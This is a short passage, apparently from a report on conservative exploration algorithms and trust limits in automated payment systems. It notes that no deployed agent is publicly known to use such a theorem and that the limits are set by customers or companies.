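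No operator appears to have published an account of a deployed agent that uses a conservative exploration theorem to decide how much to trust its counterparts. The conservative algorithms in the earlier sections ran in simulations and on recorded data, and in these payment systems a customer or a company picks the limits. A company could be using such a rule without saying so, but the controls described here don't depend on one.
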